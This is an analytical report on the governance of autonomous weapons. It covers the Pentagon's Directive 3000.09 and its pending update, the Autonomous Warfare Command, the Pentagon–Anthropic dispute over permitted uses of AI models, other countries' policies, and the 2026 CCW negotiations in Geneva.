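The directive's central requirement is that designers build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define that phrase. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Human judgment here means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why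 to use a weapon. An officer who chooses the area, time and type of target for a Harpy might exercise enough judgment without seeing the radar it hits.

American policy does not require a person in the loop, though many people think it does, including some in the military. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who worked on defences against drones and said in 2021 that a person had to authorise every engagement; the paper says the colonel "is simply wrong". In War on the Rocks, a former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls that many people in the Pentagon believed it banned autonomous weapons, and that campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling them.

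The directive's testing rules are stricter than its rule on judgment. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. This requirement is close to the self-deactivation that would have protected the refugee convoy, but the directive doesn't limit how long a munition may stay armed without a link. Developers must also reduce unintended strikes to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but the directive doesn't define "acceptable" or set a maximum error rate.

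### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior US officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the same at both stages: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before development, the officials check the design, the test plans, a preliminary legal review and the risk to people and things that aren't targets. Before fielding, they want test results, a full legal review and proof that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't behave as intended.

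| Weapon | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that can attack only the tank its operator marked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No | It defends against fast or massed attacks and fires only at objects |
| The same gun, if it also selects and fires at people | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
| A supervised gun that protects a driverless convoy from drones | No | A similar exemption covers uncrewed vehicles on operations |
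| A munition that hunts for air-defence vehicles in a chosen area | Yes | Software selects the individual target |
| A munition with an autonomous mode and an operator-approved mode | Yes | Having one autonomous mode is enough |

The last row depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. A drone like Anduril's Altius can arguably skip the senior review if it is meant to be used only with an operator approving each target. A commander who later wanted to let the software choose targets would need specific approval first, even if that took only a quick change in the settings.

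Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so an army can fly an experimental swarm that selects its own targets on a range long before any of these officials have approved it. This is sensible because the officials need test results to judge the swarm.

It is hard to tell how well the review works, because nothing public shows whether it has ever stopped or changed a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. When journalists asked again four years later, the Pentagon declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

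### Waivers, and what Congress hears about them

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause covers only that review. The duties to test a weapon and check its legality also appear elsewhere in the directive, so they seem to remain in force. After a waiver, the weapon should still be tested, but the people most likely to question the results would not review them.

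The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must explain the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. This requirement doesn't let Congress block a waiver, and a short campaign might end before the notice arrives.

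Earlier laws require the Pentagon to report annually on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and to give notice of any change to the directive within 30 days. If a new version of the directive exempted more weapons from review, the Pentagon would need fewer waivers and would send fewer notices about them, even if the risk had not fallen.

### The update due in September

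President Trump ordered a new version on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it, and required yearly reviews after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It doesn't specify how the rules on human judgment or senior approval should change.

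No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued one without publishing it, in which case the defence committees should know. For everyone else, the 2023 text remains the best guide, though it may no longer be current.

The Congressional Research Service still described the human-judgment standard as current Pentagon policy in late March. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) therefore probably overstates the change when it argues that a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the standard. But officials who are told in a memo to hurry can start to apply a word like "appropriate" differently, even if no rule changes.

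A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and warned about an update that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). His questions included how the new directive would stop autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and whether enemies might deliberately cause an incident to turn a host country against American bases (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

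Congress could make these rules less dependent on the Pentagon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. The draft would also require that people can supervise and stop these weapons, that the weapons record how they selected targets, and that the Pentagon collect reports of failures and near misses. Read literally, the requirement that people can stop the weapons might exclude munitions with no radio link, like the later versions of Russia's V2U. The current directive would allow such munitions if senior officials approved them.

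The House version lets the Pentagon decide more, and Congress was still working on the bill in early December. A stricter law would also need staff to carry it out, and Liang notes that the Pentagon's test office, which would have to check these weapons, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### Should command software count as a weapon?

Suppose orchestration software selects a truck and sends its coordinates to a drone, which destroys the truck without anyone approving the strike. The drone alone wouldn't count as an autonomous weapon, because it only flew to the coordinates it received. CSIS wants the directive's definition to include any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands munitions from elsewhere. The Pentagon would then have to review the software that selected the truck. CSIS argues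 that this follows from the directive's focus on the human role.

The existing wording may already cover this example. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to work. Software that finds the target and launches the drone could easily qualify. Just Security argues for clarifying the definitions rather than a wholesale overhaul. It also accepts that autonomy may in future lie more in a network of connected systems than in any one weapon, so in practice its position may be close to CSIS's.

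More importantly, Maven, the software that influences the most strikes today, still wouldn't count as autonomous under CSIS's proposed definition, because people approve the targets it recommends. If the reports about the Minab school are right, the new definition would have made no difference there.

CSIS also suggests more broadly that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include Maven, and it might include a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. Three of the Pentagon's busiest officials can't review every update to all of that software, and they would probably grant waivers or sign documents they hadn't read.

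Separate rules for software that recommends targets would address the problem better. They could, for instance, require a test that deliberately includes some out-of-date official records and measures how many of the resulting bad recommendations staff catch. Trump's memorandum allows for such rules, since it also ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems and standard methods for testing that AI.

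### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers over equipment and people. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had already ordered a single manager for unmanned systems in July.

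The Autonomous Warfare Command's approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by uniting the forces and industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working version of the command. The Pentagon plans to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and to propose a commander to the president by 7 January.

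Vincent writes that a new command of this kind needs a law. If Congress doesn't pass one in time, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has as defence secretary, according to the memo. The command might then start on schedule with fewer powers than planned. The Senate's draft defence bill would also create a robotics command, which would be responsible for joint training and doctrine, but its forces would fight through other commands.

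Neither the announcement nor the memo, as reported, gives the new command a role in reviewing weapons. The current directive makes the services and Special Operations Command, which has service-like powers, responsible for testing their autonomous weapons and having lawyers review them. It makes combatant commands responsible for using weapons only as approved. If the new command gets both sets of duties, it could develop a munition, arrange its tests and then use it in battle.

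That might improve control, because the people launching the munition would know how it had failed on the range. But a command that urgently needs 5,000 munitions is poorly placed to decide that they aren't ready. The money involved would add to the pressure to field them. CSIS reports that the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for 2027 for its existing autonomous warfare group, which started in late 2025 with $225 million. The three senior officials would still provide an outside check, unless the updated directive removes it.

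### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Hegseth's January order also required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. It argued that AI wasn't reliable enough to operate weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the armed forces might come to rely on a model and then find in an emergency that its maker wouldn't let them use it.

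Each side had a reasonable worry. A commander shouldn't learn during a battle that a company in San Francisco has switched something off. But a supplier that thinks its product will fail at a task is right to say so before lives depend on it, as an engine maker would.

The Pentagon's response was unusually harsh, and Liang calls it unprecedented. At the end of February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation. The lawsuits challenged the government's power to punish the company, not its clear right to refuse to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

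Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the forces depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

A supplier can still decline to sell, try to negotiate limits before signing, or, if the customer accepts it, train a model to refuse certain tasks. Its influence shrinks quickly after delivery. When a model runs on a classified network, its maker may not see what people use it for, and a lawsuit over a broken promise would come too late to protect anyone the weapon had already hit. The Pentagon can turn to another company. Weapons like the V2U don't need a model like Claude, since the recognition network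 reportedly found in the V2U is free to download.

"Lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because no American law generally prohibits autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. A company that accepts a promise to follow current policy is relying on whatever that policy becomes. Anthropic and the Pentagon also defined autonomous weapons differently. Human Rights Watch describes Anthropic's red line as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon's category is wider, so a weapon with a person on the loop could be autonomous under the directive without crossing Anthropic's red line.

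### Policies in other countries

One way to compare national policies is by whether they would prohibit a munition like the later V2U, which apparently has no link to an operator and chooses its own target in an area that people picked.

| Country | Public standard | Would it rule out such a munition? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | No, but it would need senior approval |
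| United Kingdom | Context-appropriate human involvement | Perhaps not, if people set tight enough limits before launch |
| Ukraine | No comparable policy appears to be public | No known rule against it |
| Russia | Existing law is enough | No |
| China | Rejects weapons that combine five features | Probably not |
| Israel | Human judgment as part of using any such weapon | No, and Israel makes Harpy |

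British documents use several phrases for the standard. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that a 2024 British defence manual requires "appropriate human oversight", while the wider policy calls for meaningful human control through context-appropriate human involvement. A 2022 policy paper also opposes weapons that would operate without such involvement throughout their lifecycle. Since a lifecycle includes design and planning, a British officer could argue that setting careful limits before launch is enough involvement. The Salisbury Plain trial, in which the British drones searched for targets and reported them, leaves this question open.

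China's policy excludes very few autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China called such weapons unacceptable if they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon seems to need all five features to count as unacceptable. The V2U has the first three, and arguably the fourth, but nobody has reported that it learns in flight. In 2020, a Chinese state company published video of a truck launching dozens of loitering munitions in quick succession. The video didn't show who or what would choose their targets.

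Russia has argued in Geneva that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. A 2019 Russian paper described lethal autonomous weapons as unmanned systems "other than ordnance", which might exclude loitering munitions because they are themselves ordnance. CSIS writes that Russia develops the V2U without the ethical or regulatory limits that Western countries have. That seems a fair description of Russian practice, but Russia is bound by the same rules on distinction and precautions as other countries.

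Ukraine has strong military reasons not to be the first to limit itself. In most documented cases a Ukrainian operator still picks the target, but a former minister's account of tests in Crimea suggests that this is due to the technology's limits as much as to any rule. Israel told the Geneva talks years ago that human judgment would be part of any decision to use such weapons. The dispute over Lavender shows the limits of that statement, which doesn't set how confident a commander must be before a strike.

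### Reviewing a weapon whose software keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether using it would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Britain, Ukraine, Russia and China have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel haven't, but the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires its lawyers to carry out similar reviews.

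Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. Russia doesn't appear to have published any review of the V2U or the Molniya. Britain has described its review process, but outsiders can't check the reviewers' conclusions about a particular drone.

For an ordinary shell, reviewers mainly ask whether it can be aimed properly and whether it causes needless suffering, and the answers vary little between countries or over time. For a munition that recognises vehicles, the answer depends heavily on the surroundings. The recogniser in the earlier example was reliable in a nearly empty area, but among a thousand ordinary vehicles most of its alarms were false. A useful review would approve the munition for the first setting and forbid it in the second.

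A software update can make the lawyers' conclusions out of date. In the bus example, those about the old version were of little use in assessing the new one after the 40 wrong labels.

The American directive requires changes to a fielded weapon to go through suitable testing to make sure its critical safety features still work. The weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. It can be difficult to decide when a change is large enough to require that review. Changing forty photographs among many thousands would look minor by file count, but it could still have a large effect on how the weapon behaves.

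Lawyers can't realistically review every update in full. If 20 battalions each retrained their software once a week, as Scaleout's plans might allow, there would be 1,040 new versions a year. Lawyers could instead approve a set of limits, such as permitted targets, kinds of area and a maximum false-alarm rate, and let an update go out only if it passes a fixed test. Anything outside those limits would need a new review.

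The test has to be large. If software wrongly flags a share $p$ of ordinary vehicles, the chance that it gets through $n$ test pictures without a single false alarm is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.2%, the testers need about 1,500 pictures of ordinary vehicles with no false alarms. But if only 30 of those pictures show buses, software that mistakes nearly one bus in ten for a launcher could still pass. The testers therefore need many pictures of each kind of vehicle that civilians use in the area, including buses with luggage on the roof. They also have to keep those pictures from the people who train the software, because a program can do well on images it has already seen and still fail on new ones.

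The old version should stay in use until the new one passes the full test. In the bus example, the old software would not have proposed the strike, even with the faulty camera. Units at the front will sometimes need an update immediately because the enemy has changed its camouflage, and an army could then allow the new version for a narrower set of targets while the full test runs.

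## What have governments agreed internationally?

After more than a decade of talks in Geneva, governments have agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and a list of measures for controlling them, but neither creates a new legal duty. In November 2026, they decided to turn the list into an "instrument" by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. No international rule sets a test that munitions must pass, so each army decides how strict its own test should be.

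### From expert meetings to a draft

The talks take place under the CCW, whose members add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. A protocol binds only the states that join it. Governments discussed autonomous weapons at informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. They affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people can't delegate responsibility for obeying it to machines, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains. Both governments that wanted a ban and those that wanted no new rules could accept these points.

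In 2023, the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Diplomats could therefore draft rules before deciding whether to put them in a treaty or a voluntary code.

### What the draft would prohibit and restrict

The fullest public version is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are already illegal because they cause needless suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or can't be used lawfully for some other reason. A further clause would prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. That clause would matter more to a commander choosing where to send a munition, because a weapon's effects depend partly on where it is used.

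For weapons that remain legal, the central sentence begins "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". States "should" ensure it by several means:

- a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks
- no significant changes to the mission by the weapon itself
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself
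- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

The term "context-appropriate" does not specify when a person must exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked delegates whether a person must always oversee the moment of attack or could sometimes exercise control earlier. The draft allows for earlier control, much as American policy does.

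In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the draft required human control without explicitly prohibiting weapons that lack it. It also wanted the drafters to restore an earlier requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for it.

### How the draft would apply to a swarm

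The draft has no separate rules for swarms. It describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons and other components, so 20 munitions that share information and divide up targets could count as one weapon. If a government allowed each autonomous weapon five attacks per mission, a swarm counted as one weapon could make five attacks, while 20 uncoordinated munitions could make 100. An army could get around the lower limit by switching off the coordination. A cap on the whole operation would prevent this, and the draft partly supports that approach by listing the number of attacks as part of an operation's scale.

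The rule against changing the mission would probably let the drones redivide a valley among themselves after losing one, but not extend their search to the next valley. Because a self-destruct mechanism is an alternative to remote deactivation, a swarm that nobody could contact might still comply if every drone disarmed itself on time.

### The weaker report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In the discussion recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil regretted that the report had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability. The report had also lost its clause on effects that users can't anticipate or limit. France listed other gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon changing its own mission. Those two gaps matter for software that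 battalions retrain every week. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced some of the changes at the last minute. Campaigners cited in World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* blamed the United States, Russia and their allies.

Delegates describing the final text spoke of "control and human judgment" instead of "human judgement and control". The new word order can be read as requiring only the judgment, not the control, to be human. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly".

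日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) lists some useful measures that survived: responsible human command; suitable limits on scale, target types, duration and area; an ability to stop the weapon where feasible; and a call for states to guard against automation bias. But the Red Cross objected that the group had mostly reaffirmed general principles, because it couldn't agree on what to prohibit.

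The report may be broader than the draft in one respect, because it covers weapons and components "operating together" without requiring them to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this could include a changing network in which one machine finds a target, another confirms it and a third attacks. A scout drone that sends data to such a network might then need a legal review as part of a weapon. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old, so governments will probably argue about it again.

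The description excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the timing. Swarmer's drones would be a borderline case, since an operator picks the target but the drones time their own attacks.

### The Review Conference, 16–21 November

On the opening day of the conference that was to decide the next steps, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates by video to move towards negotiating a binding instrument, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia blocked the conference's agenda the same day, and no agenda was ever adopted.

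*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the rest of the week from a viewpoint sympathetic to a treaty. Early on, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The text now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".

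On Friday afternoon a new version of the text proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then made concessions through the night. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and later that phrase was dropped too. At about 2 a.m. the text still had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 the text included neither. Delegates in the corridors said the Russian team had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference adopted the remaining text just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, according to the Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in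 Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

The United States had helped to weaken the text earlier in the week. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes Swissinfo, which names the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate. The objections Løvold reports from the last hours came from Russia.

### What the new mandate requires

Under the adopted text, the expert group must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The group will study how existing law applies, what would help states follow it, and whether the law needs further development. It must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group's first sessions are on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. The UN's disarmament office has posted the text, which will be issued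 as document CCW/CONF.VII/11.

| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal before the conference | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
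| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

This decision does not require any state to change or give up a weapon. If the group recommends a binding protocol in 2028, all the parties must still agree to adopt it. At least 20 states must then accept the protocol before it takes effect, and it will bind only the states that accept it.

Dropping the word "negotiate" from the mandate probably hurt the treaty's supporters less than the long night of talks suggests. A negotiating group would also have worked by consensus, so Russia could still have blocked its treaty in 2028. The loss of the prohibitions and the presumption of a protocol mattered more, and supporters now have to win them again. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". It does go beyond the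 previous one, which required only elements of an instrument.

### Why governments disagree

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a new treaty. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disputes while drafting it, instead of discussing them all again first. Austria also fears that differing national interpretations would undermine the law. The Red Cross, whose recommended limits go well beyond the September report, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", according to Jurist. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 supportive states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist says the figure includes states merely open to negotiating.

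The United States argues that a non-binding text would be easier to revise as technology changes, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argues that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about revision is a good one for technical standards, such as how to test a recogniser, but weaker for limits on area and duration, which would make sense whatever software a munition carried.

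Russia considers existing law sufficient, sees advantages in these weapons, and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. That would let Russia decide that choosing a search area before launch is enough human control for the V2U.

China supports developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. It may be further from the states seeking a treaty than this suggests, because its own description of unacceptable weapons covers so few. Israel has opposed the latest UN resolution, and its stated policy of using human judgment allows it to keep Harpy. Ukraine was not among the 44 states that a United Nations working paper (2025) listed as ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. If Ukraine joined a treaty and Russia did not, the treaty would restrict only one side in their war.

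Several other governments care most about keeping the major powers in the talks. France would accept a negotiating mandate but was ready to settle for less. India wants time to compare how countries apply the agreed elements, and worries that new rules could stigmatise the technology. Singapore warned that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons did not join.

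### Votes at the General Assembly

States in the UN General Assembly decide by majority. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A milder text had won 156 votes in the committee a year earlier. The American position has hardened since 2023, when the United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

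These resolutions are recommendations. The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution called for negotiations on an instrument, and a state could vote for that while wanting the instrument to be voluntary.

### Declarations on military AI

Governments have found it easier to agree on voluntary principles for military AI in general. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration that more than 50 states have since endorsed. It commits them to legal reviews, testing, training and an ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. A separate conference series, REAIM, began in The Hague that year. The 2026 conference drew 1,200 participants and more than 80 delegations and ended with a report called "Pathways to Action", according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. UN representatives there began work on voluntary measures for the companies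 that supply the technology.

Such declarations can cover software like Maven, which the Geneva talks mostly leave aside because people decide whether to act on its recommendations. But the declarations are not legally binding, and the countries most likely to ignore one are also the least likely to endorse it.

### Checking a limit that lies in software

Suppose a treaty required every loitering munition to have a radio link and to wait for an operator's approval. Inspectors could check the first requirement in a warehouse. If 50 of 1,000 munitions had no radio, examining 60 at random would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

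$$1-0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

The second requirement is much harder to check, because all 1,000 munitions could pass inspection on Monday and receive a software update on Tuesday that lets them attack without approval.

A digital fingerprint would help. This is a short code calculated from a program, and almost any change to the program changes the code. Inspectors could test one version of the software, record its fingerprint and compare that with the fingerprint of the software in a munition that failed to explode. But armies would have to let outsiders test the software, and the tests could reveal which decoys fool it. Inspectors could also miss a hidden mode that their tests never triggered.

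Treaty writers could prefer limits that investigators can check from physical evidence. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could see that the Russian drones had no antennas, so they could easily have shown a breach of a rule requiring a communications link. They could also read the drones' list of target types, which might expose a munition built to hunt people, though the list could be encrypted in the next version. Investigators could partly check a duration limit if each munition had a separate timer that cut power to the warhead.

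Arms treaties don't need perfect verification. The CCW protocol that banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them, has no inspectors, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞. The landmine treaty relies mainly on governments' annual reports and on outside researchers. Mines are easier to monitor, though, because they stay in the ground and an expert can identify them by sight. A strike looks the same whether software or a pilot chose the target, so cheating on a treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to expose, and honest members would have more reason to suspect one another.

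### A treaty without the major military powers

Løvold concludes that states wanting legal rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. That conference would probably face the same demand for consensus. The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that way in 2013, after three states blocked consensus. Willing states could also negotiate among themselves, as some did to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

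Both treaties achieved a lot without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 states joined the mine ban, and its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Members of the cluster-munition treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared. The treaties also affected non-members. The last American maker of cluster munitions stopped production in 2016, partly because of the political climate.

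The war in Ukraine is the best evidence for the sceptics. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used both weapons extensively. The United States, also outside both treaties, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending antipersonnel mines the following year. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the mine treaty, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the mine treaty. All six countries had kept their commitments for years, and they gave them up or suspended them because they feared Russia.

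Autonomous munitions would be harder to ban than either. Many armies could manage without mines, but they expect to need drones that keep working through jamming. The parts are also ordinary commercial goods, so closing a few factories would achieve less. A narrow treaty that banned autonomous munitions that target people, and set strict limits on time and area for the rest, would have better prospects. Its members could still use terminal guidance against a tank that a pilot had marked.

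Such a treaty could still influence its members' exports, investment and weapon design. It would also affect alliances. If Britain joined and the United States did not, British officers would need to know whether the treaty let their drones pass targets to an American swarm that attacks without approval. The cluster-munition treaty lets members fight alongside non-members but forbids members to request the use of cluster munitions when they alone control the choice of weapon.

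South Africa wants negotiations but fears that moving them outside the CCW would deepen divisions. The history of landmines suggests that governments can use both routes. CCW members tightened the convention's mine protocol in 1996, a year before a separate treaty banned anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel accepted the tighter protocol but did not join the ban. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could likewise write a strict treaty for themselves and keep working in the CCW on weaker limits that Russia and the United States might accept.
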